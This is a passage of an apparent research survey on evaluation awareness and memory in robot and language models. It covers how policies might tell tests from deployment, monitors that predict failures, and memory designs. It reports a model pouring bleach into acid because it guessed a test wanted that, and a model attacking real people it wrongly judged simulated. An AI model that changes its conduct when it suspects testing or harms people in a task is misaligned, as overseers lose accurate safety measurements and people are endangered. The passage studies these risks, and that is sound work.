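The short camera history may not explain the drop from 19% to 6%. The models in the simulator lost only their older frames and their earlier reasoning. The written part of the conversation, including the operator's messages and the model's own commands, appears to have stayed, so the models could still have had a record of what had happened earlier.

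The results from the two step-by-step settings don't fit well with the idea that a short history reduces suspicion. A sensor log is text, so the log setting probably kept a fuller record of past observations than the simulator did. Suspicion should then have been higher with the log, but all three open models were less suspicious with it than in the simulator. This doesn't establish that a short history increases suspicion, because the simulator also added rendered images and a moving arm.

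The simulator also added some odd events. When the arm failed to put an object down properly in certain places, such as a sink or the toy box, the test software sometimes completed the placement by setting the object upright. This happened in 398 of the 3,800 step-by-step episodes. Someone comparing the images before and after might have noticed the change, but Alt doesn't report whether any model detected it.

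The average also depends heavily on which models show their reasoning, and DeepSeek's model alone accounts for 255 of the 397 suspicious episodes. A VLA, which turns images directly into joint movements instead of calling ready-made skills, might respond to different cues.

The harmless controls give a better idea of what aroused suspicion. In the first setting, DeepSeek's model suspected a test in 80% of the controls, more than in the hazardous version, so a question about an imaginary robot apparently looked like a test with or without a hazard. In the simulator, it suspected a test in 14% of the controls and 29% of the hazardous tasks. The hazard may have caused that difference, but the operator's behavior may have too. When a model declined a hazardous request, the operator pushed back up to three times with fixed replies, but the operator never pushed back in the controls. The fixed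 replies didn't respond to the model's arguments, and a model could notice this only if its own objection was still in the conversation.

### Did suspicion make the models safer?

Alt warns that if the pattern in DeepSeek's model (24% unsafe when suspicious, 39% otherwise) holds more generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in deployment. However, much of the gap arises because the model was most often suspicious in the setting where it answered written questions, and it was almost never unsafe there anyway. The published counts imply that even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, the model would have been unsafe in about 28% of suspicious episodes and 37% of the rest.

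According to two rows of the table, DeepSeek's model suspected a test in 57% of the episodes with a written plan and 9% of those with a sensor log, but it was unsafe in almost the same share of both. This is only weak evidence that suspicion didn't affect safety, because the settings differ in other ways that might have cancelled out an effect.

Suspecting a test can also lead a model to act unsafely. In one episode, DeepSeek's model had to decide whether to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine. It concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation, considered that refusing might be the right answer, then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses a four-step scale that separates recognising a test from changing an answer because of it. This episode would probably fall in the top category, although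 the change made the model's action more dangerous.

### How ordinary chores lower suspicion

Alt put ordinary chores before each hazard to reduce suspicion. In the knife task, for example, the operator first asks the robot to put a rubber duck in the toy box. In the simulator the model does the chore itself, and in the other settings it receives a report that the chore is done. Alt gives no suspicion rates for the early versions without chores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

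Probability theory can explain why such a history might reassure a model. Suppose it has learned that a hazard like the knife and toy box is nine times as common in tests as in homes, and that an ordinary chore beforehand is three times as common in homes. Start from even odds and treat the cues as independent:

| What the model remembers | Odds of a test | Confidence in a test |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard alone | 9:1 | 90% |
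| The hazard and one chore | 3:1 | 75% |
| The hazard and two chores | 1:1 | 50% |

A model with a short window would still estimate a 90% chance that it is being tested, because the chores would have left its window by the time the hazard matters. Forgetting them would make this test easier to detect.

This doesn't contradict the rule that a longer window contains at least as much information, because that rule describes an ideal guesser. The model in the example has learned from older tests, and Alt's chores make the new test look more like ordinary work to it. If later models learn that safety tests often begin with such chores, the chores will no longer have this effect.

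### What gives tests away to language models

Researchers have studied these cues more thoroughly in language models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment, for example by implausible replies from a simulated computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and ran similar tasks in a simulation. It then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

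The same simulation was much easier to recognise when the tasks gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The models' outputs often cited the high stakes as a reason. A robot laboratory could make the same comparison by recording chores in a real household and again in a mock kitchen. If a model can't distinguish the two sets of recordings but does recognise a hazard test, the hazard gives the test away, and making the kitchen more realistic will do little to disguise it.

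The format of a question alone can give a test away. Donnelly and colleagues trained a language model to add a marker when it recognised a test. The marker appeared on over 99% of questions from two standard question-and-answer benchmarks, but in 0.2% of cases or fewer on two sets of longer, agentic tasks. This resembles SayDo's higher suspicion in single answers. But even when the prompt stated that the longer tasks were evaluations, the marker appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of cases, so it may have worked badly on those tasks.

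More recent models spot simulated tests more easily. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer for another. The tested model was asked which of two transcripts looked more realistic, a Petri audit or a record of real use. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit in 10% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. When the simulating model revised each of its moves using the tested model's criticism, the figures rose to 26%, 7% and 6%.

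SayDo's 6% is only a lower bound, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. How often they do so is uncertain even in well-known cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, the newer model in the AISI comparison described earlier, Donnelly and colleagues give a recognition rate of 45.5%, while *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives 80%. Both cite the same system card, the report Anthropic published with the model.

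Some developers now also check a model's activations for evidence that it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

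A model can also make the opposite mistake and take something real for part of a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed. A robot trained mostly in simulation could conceivably mistake a real person in its kitchen for a simulated one, though nobody has reported such a case.

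### Does a longer transcript arouse more suspicion?

No published experiment seems to vary only the length of a model's history and measure the effect on its suspicion of being tested. The closest is a comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues that wasn't designed to test length. They let the simulating model continue for up to 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation, and then selected the most realistic or most alarming branch. The selected branches had three to five times as many words as ordinary audits, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion in them. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest length could be the reason.

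Their other results show the opposite pattern. Audits revised for realism also became longer, and the models voiced less suspicion in them. A careless simulator has more chances to make a mistake in a long transcript, but a careful one can use the length to introduce its scenario gradually. In both comparisons, the content changed along with the length.

SayDo contains a smaller comparison of this kind. Two of its tasks involve a beaker of the same bacterial culture, which the robot should not pour down the sink. One task has two chores before the hazard and the other has one. Models acted unsafely at nearly the same rate in both, in 112 of 360 episodes with two chores and 103 of 360 with one. Alt doesn't report suspicion by task but has released all the episodes, so others could check whether it differs. Because the two tasks also have slightly different instructions and objects, a cleaner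 test would run the same simulator tasks with one, three or all of the past camera frames and leave everything else unchanged.

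## The difference between suffering a distribution shift and noticing one

A robot policy can behave differently in deployment because its inputs have changed, even if nothing in its internal state represents the change. A longer history gives the policy more evidence of the change, but also more inputs that can mislead it.

### Three ways the inputs can change

Suppose $s_i$ is the true state of the kitchen at step $i$, $o_i$ is what the robot observes, $h_i$ is its observation window and $a_i$ is its action. The probability of a whole stretch of experience is then a product:

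$$P(s_1)\prod_i P(o_i \mid s_i)\;\pi(a_i \mid h_i)\;P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Each kind of distribution shift changes different terms:

- **Appearance.** A patterned tablecloth or a moved camera changes $P(s_1)$ or $P(o_i \mid s_i)$. One frame can show it.
- **Physics.** If the mug is heavier than usual or the gripper pads have worn smooth, the same command has a different result, so $P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$ changes. A policy usually has to compare what it did with what happened.
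- **Histories.** When the trained policy replaces the human demonstrator, $\pi$ changes. The robot misses the mug, tries again and nudges a plate, which rarely happens in near-perfect demonstrations.

Observation histories shift as soon as the policy controls the arm, whether in a laboratory trial or a home. This shift can therefore distinguish demonstrations from rollouts, but it doesn't by itself distinguish tests from deployment.

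Changes in appearance are often easy to detect. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained a classifier on OpenVLA's representation of the instruction and the first image, before the policy acted. The classifier separated altered scenes from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.945. It caught every changed camera angle but only 61% of changed layouts, and it wrongly flagged 6% of unaltered scenes. It was trained on labelled examples of the same seven kinds of change, so it might miss a new kind. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered episodes, so a shift doesn't imply failure.

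### Cues that predict an action without causing it

Some shifts do harm because the policy has learned to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can predict braking well from the light, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

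Past observations can mislead a policy in the same way as the dashboard light, because they often reveal what the demonstrator was just doing. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for several video games and simulated control tasks. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match the originals, or never matched them. In the game Pong, the extra input improved predictions on unseen demonstrations but lowered the score in actual play. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with the other's 3.4.

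A single image can also cause this confusion, as the camera viewpoints did for π0. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated robot trained to pass a red cube between its grippers did much worse after the researchers removed six irrelevant cubes from the table.

The copycat problem is the form of causal confusion that does depend on history. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a car waiting at a red light. The demonstrator brakes until the light turns green, then accelerates. In a recording of 200 moments, a policy that repeats the previous action makes only one error, when the demonstrator switches to accelerating, but on the road it keeps braking and never sets off.

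Wen and colleagues propose two conditions for copying: the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated, and the policy can work out the previous action from its window. Two frames are often enough to work out the previous action because they show which way the arm or car is moving.

A test of this idea used six simulated bodies and a small network trained to predict each action from the previous nine. In every case, the imitating policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error for the imitating policy was about an eighth of the error for the expert. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to perform worse.

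Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy isn't trained to discard information it needs to predict that action. Combined with a limit on how much information the features carry, this raised the average reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. But even without the remedy, two frames beat one on five of the six bodies, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. The copycat problem therefore reduced the benefit of history in these tests but usually didn't cancel it.

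### Too many histories to cover

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that copying is one symptom of a more general problem, which is that demonstrations cover a small share of possible histories, mostly the ones in which everything goes well. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each moment could look ten different ways, there would be 100 histories of two moments and a million of six.

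Suppose a task has five grasps, and a demonstrator misses each with 5% probability while the policy misses each with 40% probability, all independently. Exactly three misses then occur in 23% of rollouts but in only about one demonstration in 900, so a set of 200 demonstrations would probably contain no such episode. After the third miss, a policy that receives only the current image may still receive familiar views, while one that receives the whole sequence has an input unlike those in its training data.

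To test whether better training could solve this, Sobol Mark and colleagues used a simulated task in which a robot enters the code 1112134 on buttons that change places between episodes. The policy needs to know how many buttons it has pressed. They added an auxiliary loss (an extra training objective) that trained the image encoder to predict this number.

The extra objective improved accuracy on unseen demonstrations. On the policy's own rollouts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven counts. The share of buttons the robot pressed correctly fell from about 56% to 19%. The objective rewarded any feature that correlated with the count in demonstrations, and many of those correlations evidently broke down once the policy controlled the robot.

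Predicting longer action chunks made the policy's features degrade less between demonstrations and rollouts. The features became 7.2 times worse at indicating the count with chunks of 10 actions, but only 2.9 times worse with chunks of 50.

### Keeping only the frames that matter

BPP, short for Big Picture Policies, changes the policy's input to the current observation plus a set of stored keyframes. About once a second, a separate vision-language model (Gemini 3 Pro) answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that frame as a keyframe. Because an answer takes three to five seconds, the training procedure withholds any keyframe less than three seconds old.

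This makes many different histories look alike. An episode with two missed scoops and one good scoop produces the same single event as an episode with one good scoop, so that input is more likely to have appeared in training.

Sobol Mark and colleagues compared four policies on a real two-armed robot. One of them, past-token prediction, receives regularly spaced past frames and also learns to output its own past actions.

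| Task | Current observation only | Regular past frames | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort three pieces and restack them | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Mean of the four tasks | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

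BPP's average is nearly 70% higher than the next best method's. The sorting row gives the average share of the task completed, and BPP finished the whole task in only 2 of 18 attempts. It completed the drawer task in 6 of 18 attempts. Some of its failures came from the detector. When the vision-language model mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, the robot signalled too early that it had finished.

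### How much of the fragility comes from too little data?

Plain histories can work much better than these results suggest. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 single-task policies with different window lengths, network designs and amounts of data. Longer windows reduced success on tasks that required pushing or precise placement when policies were trained on half the usual number of demonstrations, but most of the loss disappeared with twice the usual number. On their version of the marshmallow task, a policy with a window of 92 observations achieved high success after training on only 100 demonstrations.

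One common network design often failed completely with long windows, while another, which let the network attend to each past moment separately, still performed well. Sobol Mark and colleagues likewise found that regular past frames matched BPP on the mug task when there were enough demonstrations.

The two groups disagree about what goes wrong. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and later returns it to where it started. When policies with long windows managed the pushing, they usually returned the block to the correct side. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that such policies fail mainly at moving the object, whereas in the code-entry experiment the policy lost track of the count. The tasks and networks differ, so both groups could be right. Neither tested a large VLA, which may be less fragile because of its broader training,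 as the π0.6 results with MEM suggest.

### Behaving differently without noticing

On the real marshmallow task, the policy with regular past frames sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had succeeded. Sobol Mark and colleagues interpret this as the policy replaying demonstration sequences regardless of what the cameras show. Comparing the policy's behaviour on recorded demonstrations with its behaviour on the robot would show a clear difference, but nothing in the result suggests that the policy recognised that it had left its training data.

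The code-entry experiment suggests that the policy did not notice the distribution shift. Unfamiliar histories made the policy's features less informative about the task, and it pressed the wrong buttons. A policy that had detected the unfamiliarity and could use that information might have slowed down or relied more on the current image.

This evidence is indirect, because nobody probed these policies to see whether they distinguish demonstration histories from rollout histories. Such a probe might well succeed, since the inputs differ, but that would not be enough to show that a policy notices the shift. As with recognising a test, the same internal state would also have to appear after quite different departures from training, such as a missed grasp and a heavier mug, and affect what the arm does.

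The two cases call for different precautions in safety testing. A policy that performs worse because of its own errors will usually do so in tests too, because tests are also rollouts. Engineers can find the problem by running enough trials under realistic conditions. A policy that recognised deployment could pass those trials and behave differently afterwards.

### Working out the physics from a few seconds of movement

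Some robot policies do use history to form an internal estimate of their circumstances. The classic example is the policy that controls OpenAI's robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained it by trial and error in simulators with widely varying physics, including cube size, weight and gravity. The policy had a recurrent memory but did not receive these values as input.

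Akkaya and colleagues then trained a small network to read the simulated cube's properties from that memory. At the start of an episode, the network barely beat chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Within about five seconds of handling, it was right over 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass made less difference to how the hand should turn the cube. A policy that tossed a plain block around stored more about the block's mass.

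The policy also used what it had learned. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged roughly four seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer again, although the physics had not changed.

Akkaya and colleagues also changed the physics while leaving the memory alone. The hand then failed more often than when they erased its memory. They think it kept making movements that suited the old physics. If so, the memory that let the policy adapt also made it more likely to fail after a sudden change.

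Newer walking controllers do this over longer periods. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy, with a memory of up to about 18 seconds, on many kinds of computer-generated robots. The policy received no description of the robots' bodies. Its activations for four humanoid robots looked similar during the first second of walking but formed separate groups by the fifth second.

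On ten unfamiliar simulated robots, the policy covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, and 98% after five seconds of practice. A version that received a description of the body but remembered only 64 time steps, or just over a second, covered 78%. A recurrent network with the same training covered only 37%, so memory alone wasn't enough. On real robots, the policy switched from rolling to walking when Liu and colleagues locked the wheels. It could also use its memory of one fall to do better on the next attempt.

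These policies come much closer to noticing a shift than the marshmallow policy does. Their internal states track a property of the world and help them act on it. But they learned this because training varied the physics and rewarded adaptation. Training a VLA to imitate demonstrations from a few similar robots does much less to encourage this, even if the VLA has a long observation window.

A model can also recognise the physics of its environment without recognising that it is deployed. If the training simulators cover a wide enough range, the real world may look like one more variation. The physics would distinguish a test from deployment if engineers always tested in a simulator with, for example, the same unrealistic friction, but it would reveal little if they tested the same robot with the same mugs that it later handles in a home.

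### Detectors outside the policy

Engineers can also add a separate monitor that warns when a VLA is likely to fail. Such monitors show which signs of trouble need a history:

| Detector | What it reads | History it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope, altered scene | First image and instruction | None | AUROC 0.945 |
| VLA-Scope, coming failure | Actions and activations so far | 60 actions | AUROC 0.850 |
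| VLA-FAIL, unusual activations | Current activations | None | Precision–recall score 0.64 |
| VLA-FAIL, inconsistent plans | Successive action chunks | Previous chunk and a running average | Precision–recall score 0.75 |

The precision–recall score reflects both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the detector catches. A perfect score is 1, and the score isn't comparable with AUROC. The VLA-FAIL figures are averages for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes.

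Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare plans by using the fact that a robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before computing a new one. The unused part of the old chunk and the start of the new one then cover the same moments. If the old plan puts the gripper over the mug in half a second and the new plan puts it over the plate, the two disagree. The detector divides the disagreement by how far the arm is moving, to give $d_t$, and updates a running score:

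$$\text{score}_t = 0.9\,\text{score}_{t-1} + 0.1\,d_t$$

A single change of plan barely raises the score. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a constant level, the score takes seven updates to pass half that level. This avoids false alarms when the robot reasonably changes its plan, but it delays the warning. The detector that uses current activations tends to react earlier but less accurately.

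The two detectors catch different failures. On a real block task with π0.5, comparing plans scored 0.95 and reading activations scored 0.73. On a long drawer task, they scored 0.62 and 0.69. Seligmann and colleagues found that comparing plans worked well when the robot moved jerkily, while reading activations was often better when it repeated a failed action in a loop. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans and activations may look normal.

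π0.5 itself receives no past images. The history in the plan comparison is in the monitor, which can detect a growing inconsistency that the policy cannot. The same separation applies to Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), who report in *Progress Probes P²* that simple probes of π0.5's activations detect failures as well as or better than monitors built on separate vision-language models. A monitor can act on information in the activations whether or not the policy uses it. Only if engineers feed the alarm back into the policy does it become something the policy could respond to.

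Detectors also suffer from distribution shift. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe with limits on its rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, those limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

### Cures for fragility can remove the evidence

A longer window makes changes in physics and in the policy's own behaviour easier to detect in principle. It also exposes the policy to more misleading patterns, especially when demonstrations are few. Developers have a strong practical reason to fix this problem, but some of the fixes also make those changes harder to detect.

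Keyframes leave out most of a robot's slips and retries, which are some of the evidence that separates training from deployment. When a model is trained on the robot's own rollouts, as in the fleets described earlier, slips and retries are also common in the training data, so they no longer distinguish training from deployment.

Training in varied simulators has a less predictable effect. It makes unfamiliar physics less harmful by teaching the policy to estimate the physics from its own experience. If a laboratory's test simulator has distinctive physics, the policy could use that same estimate to distinguish the simulator from a real kitchen.

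## What memory designs store, and what each would let a robot notice

Two robots with equally long memories can retain quite different things. Torne and colleagues tried three kinds of memory on the same model, π0.6. One stored only past joint states, which helped when the robot had to remember its own movements but not when it had to recall which drawer a person had put an object in. Another averaged all past images into a single memory token, and the robot had trouble remembering where several mugs had stood or how many items were left in a grocery bag. The third, their own design MEM, was the only one that did well on every kind of memory task in the comparison.

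A robot's chances of noticing a reset, a test or a change in its surroundings therefore depend on both what its memory keeps and how far back it reaches. Like an observation window, a memory can't contain more information about the robot's situation than the history it was computed from, and it usually contains much less. What the memory keeps depends largely on what the developers trained it to do.

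### MEM: recent video and written notes

MEM, from March 2026, stores the last few seconds as video and everything older as text. A policy that processed every observation since the start of a fifteen-minute task would be too slow, so Torne and colleagues approximate it with a controller and a planner:

$$\pi(A_t, l', m' \mid o_{\text{all}}, m, g) \approx \pi_{\text{planner}}(l', m' \mid o_t, m, g)\;\pi_{\text{controller}}(A_t \mid o_{\text{recent}}, l', g)$$

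Here $g$ is the overall task, $o_{\text{all}}$ is the long history, $o_{\text{recent}}$ is the last part of it and $m$ is the text written so far. The planner receives the current images, $o_t$, and its own notes, and outputs the next subtask, $l'$, together with a new version of the notes, $m'$. The controller receives that subtask and the recent video, and outputs an action chunk, $A_t$. This nearly reverses Kadam and Parsa's general formula, in which the planner gets all the images and the controller only the current ones. (Elsewhere in their paper, Torne and colleagues give the planner the recent images too.)

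The video covers five seconds in pretraining and up to 54 seconds after further training on particular tasks. The backbone gets only the current frame's image tokens, so the encoder has to merge anything useful from earlier frames into them. An engineer's arm that crossed the picture three seconds ago can affect the robot's next movement only if the encoder has learned to keep some trace of it in those tokens.

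The notes cover much longer periods. While the robot cleans a kitchen, the planner might add "picked up a bowl" to a sentence about a plate it has already put away. To produce training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of subtasks in each recorded episode, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarise whatever still mattered for the rest of the task. They also told it to compress the summary, so that three bowls of different colours become "three bowls" once their colours no longer matter.

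With both video and notes as memory, π0.6 could clean a kitchen or collect the ingredients for a recipe, tasks that take up to fifteen minutes. Without the video, the robot could get stuck washing the same plate, and without the notes it lost track of steps and of doors it had left open.

The notes are probably a poor place to look for signs of a test. According to Torne and colleagues, the language model that wrote the training examples was given subtasks and outcomes, not the video. Its summaries would have mentioned a clipboard or a strip of tape only if a subtask did. The planner could in principle write about such things, but nothing in its training encouraged it to.

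### Why a complete list of subtasks did worse

Torne and colleagues also tried a simpler text memory that listed every past subtask, up to a maximum length, but it worked significantly worse than the summaries. In most demonstrations, each subtask appears once, because the person controlling the robot seldom fails. A robot acting on its own may fail three times to pick up a bowl before succeeding, so its list contains "pick up bowl" four times in a row. Such lists were rare in the planner's training data. The summary avoids this problem because it changes only after the robot has picked up the bowl.

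The summary therefore improves the robot's performance by leaving out a difference between demonstrations and rollouts. Suppose a repeated subtask appears in 2% of demonstrations and 50% of rollouts. The total variation distance between the demonstration lists and the rollout lists is then at least 0.48. If the summaries omit every repeat and are otherwise alike, the distance between them is 0. Keyframes can have the same effect, as the results for BPP suggested.

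The failures don't vanish from the robot's memory immediately. They stay in the video for some seconds, and MEM can use them there.

### Changing strategy after a failed attempt

In the chopstick experiment, π0.6 with memory learned to change its grasp after a miss because of how Torne and colleagues trained it. When they trained the model on a person's correction, they kept the preceding failed attempt in its video memory, so it could learn which change of grasp follows which mistake. The researchers trained it with the table in the upper half of its height range and tested it at the lowest setting.

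A second task used a refrigerator with no obvious sign of which side the door opened on. Some of the training recordings came from people who didn't know either, so those recordings showed a pull on the wrong side followed by one on the correct side. A trial counted as a success if the robot opened the door within four grasps. The version with memory succeeded much more often. According to Physical Intelligence, it tried one side and then the other, while the version without memory kept repeating the same approach.

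A policy could pass this test without memory by tossing a coin to pick a side. If each grasp allows one pull, it would open the door within four grasps 15 times out of 16. Randomness helps the absent-minded driver in the same way. The memoryless π0.6 evidently didn't randomise enough to benefit.

These experiments show a VLA responding to the failure of its last attempt, a fact about its own situation that the current image might not reveal. The same video could show a person reaching in to free a stuck gripper. But the corrections trained the model to respond to failed grasps, and no comparable training taught it to treat the person as a sign that it is in a trial.

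### Keeping selected frames

Another approach is to keep only a few past images. *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MemER, which trains a vision-language model to nominate frames worth keeping and to choose the next subtask, which a separate VLA carries out. On RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 tasks that depend on the past, MemER succeeds in 42.4% of trials, compared with 17.9% for π0.5 without a memory.

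A stored frame can preserve details that nobody thought to write down. If MemER kept a frame because the mug in it mattered, the frame would also show the tape under the mug. But signs of a test that appear only in discarded frames would be lost. Torne and colleagues point out that widely spaced keyframes can make it harder to estimate how the robot and its surroundings move. A policy with such a memory might recall where the mug was but have too little evidence to detect that the gripper pads are slipping.

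*MemoryWAM* (2026) combines whole frames with compressed ones. The model is closely related to a VLA, but it is built on a video generator instead of a vision-language model and learns to predict future images as well as actions. It keeps the first two frames of an episode and the last four in full, at 120 tokens each. It also keeps eight learned summary tokens for every past frame. After 1,600 frames, this comes to about 13,500 tokens, compared with 192,000 for keeping every frame in full.

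On RMBench, another memory benchmark, MemoryWAM succeeded in 83.0% of trials and π0.5 in 10.4%. Removing one part of the memory at a time shows that different tasks depend on different parts:

| Version | Covering blocks | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Complete memory | 98% | 87% |
| Without the opening frames | 58% | 90% |
| Without the summary tokens | 75% | 5% |
| Without the recent frames | 96% | 69% |
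| Every past frame kept in full | 96% | 87% |

The opening frames could be especially informative about tests. At the start of a trial, an engineer has just arranged the objects and may still be stepping away from the table. A model with a five-second window loses that view five seconds later, but MemoryWAM keeps it until the end of the episode and could compare it with the present scene at any time. The summary tokens also accumulate at a steady rate, so in principle their number indicates how long the episode has lasted. Nobody appears to have checked whether the policy compares the scenes or uses the tokens to track time.

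The last row of the table shows that compression did not reduce performance on these two tasks. This is good evidence that the summary tokens keep what the tasks require, but it doesn't show what else they keep. Training to predict future images might make them retain more of the background than training on actions alone would. For example, if a person walks behind the robot arm and is about to reappear, remembering the person helps predict the next image, even if the person doesn't affect the robot's next movement.

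### Letting training decide what to store

A policy can also learn its own format for memory. *μVLA* (2026) tests a very simple version, which adds 64 memory tokens to OpenVLA-OFT. At each step, the backbone processes these tokens along with the current images and instruction, then passes their updated values to the next step. The software resets them to the same starting values at the beginning of every episode.

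On five MIKASA-Robo tasks, average success rose from 42% to 84%. Presenting the training episodes in their original order accounted for 6 percentage points of that gain, raising success from 42% to 48%. On a task that required recalling a colour, replacing the memory with random noise reduced success from 94% to 9%, so the policy relied on the memory.

In the colour task, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps, then an empty table for five more, and then has to choose among several cubes. The memory tokens changed sharply at both transitions. Resetting the table without clearing the memory might produce a similar jump. But the jump may reflect only a sudden change in the picture, so it wouldn't show that the policy represents the reset as the start of a new trial.

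The memory had no fixed time limit, but in practice it faded. Each phase of the colour task lasted one to five steps in training, and when phases lasted 20 steps, the policy lost about three quarters of its recall. It also learned little about kinds of memory it hadn't needed in training. On four tasks that require the robot to track its own progress while rotating an object, it succeeded in at most 2% of trials, no better than versions without memory. A memory trained to hold colours for a few seconds is therefore unlikely to record who was in the room.

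*LaMem-VLA* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses two stores, one for visual features and one for the model's internal features for action. Each store holds at most 16 entries. When one overflows, the model replaces the most similar pair of neighbouring entries with their average. For each decision, it retrieves the eight entries in each store that best match the present situation and condenses them into 12 tokens in total.

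This raised the number of successful trials on four simulated tasks from 55 to 71 out of 96. The tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, don't obviously require memory, so the gain is weak evidence that the model can recall something it no longer sees.

LaMem-VLA merges similar memory entries, so it can lose most of the information about how long a scene lasted. If the kitchen robot waits in front of an unchanging table, ten frames and a hundred frames can both shrink to a single entry. If an engineer appears briefly, the entry for that moment differs from its neighbours and might survive longer. Even then, the robot may not retrieve that entry while it is looking for a mug, because retrieval favours memories that resemble the current scene and instruction.

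*Mem4Act* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly trains the memory to preserve particular facts, which neither of these designs does. The paper argues that training on actions alone gives a memory too little guidance, because two histories can call for the same next movement even when the difference between them matters later. The 512-token memory is first trained to answer questions about past events, hidden objects and planned actions, and to reconstruct visual features of important frames. It is then trained together with the policy. The resulting model succeeds in 49.9% of trials on RoboMME and 81.5% on four real-robot tasks.

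Training on questions could help a robot notice tests if the questions happened to cover relevant facts. For example, a question about which person moved the cup would train the model to remember people. This training also lets engineers inspect the memory by asking what happened earlier, but they should expect reliable answers only to the kinds of questions used in training. Those probably wouldn't include whether engineers with clipboards were present.

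### Remembering only its own actions

*ActMem-VLA* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a record of its past actions but no past images. (It is a different design from ActMem, the model that Dong and colleagues tested on wine pouring.) A small recurrent network condenses the actions the arm has carried out, and its output influences the first steps of turning random numbers into a new action chunk. The unmodified π0.5 model completes the remaining steps.

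In one example, a robot weighs an apple and then puts it in a basket. It holds the apple above the scale both before and after weighing it, and the two views look nearly identical. When a real robot did this with a mango, it succeeded in 10% of trials with plain π0.5 and 65% with the action record. Across four such tasks, the robot succeeded in 51 of 80 trials with the record and 28 without it. Counting was still difficult, and the robot succeeded in only 35% of trials when it had to press a button three times and then move aside.

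Zhao and colleagues also found a weakness in LIBERO-Mem, a common simulated test of memory. When π0.5 had 600 steps to finish, it succeeded nearly every time on several tasks without any memory. It could repeat the same cycle of movements until the scene happened to meet the condition for success. They therefore set a shorter limit for each task, based on the length of the demonstrations. Without such a limit, a high score may not show that a policy keeps track of its progress.

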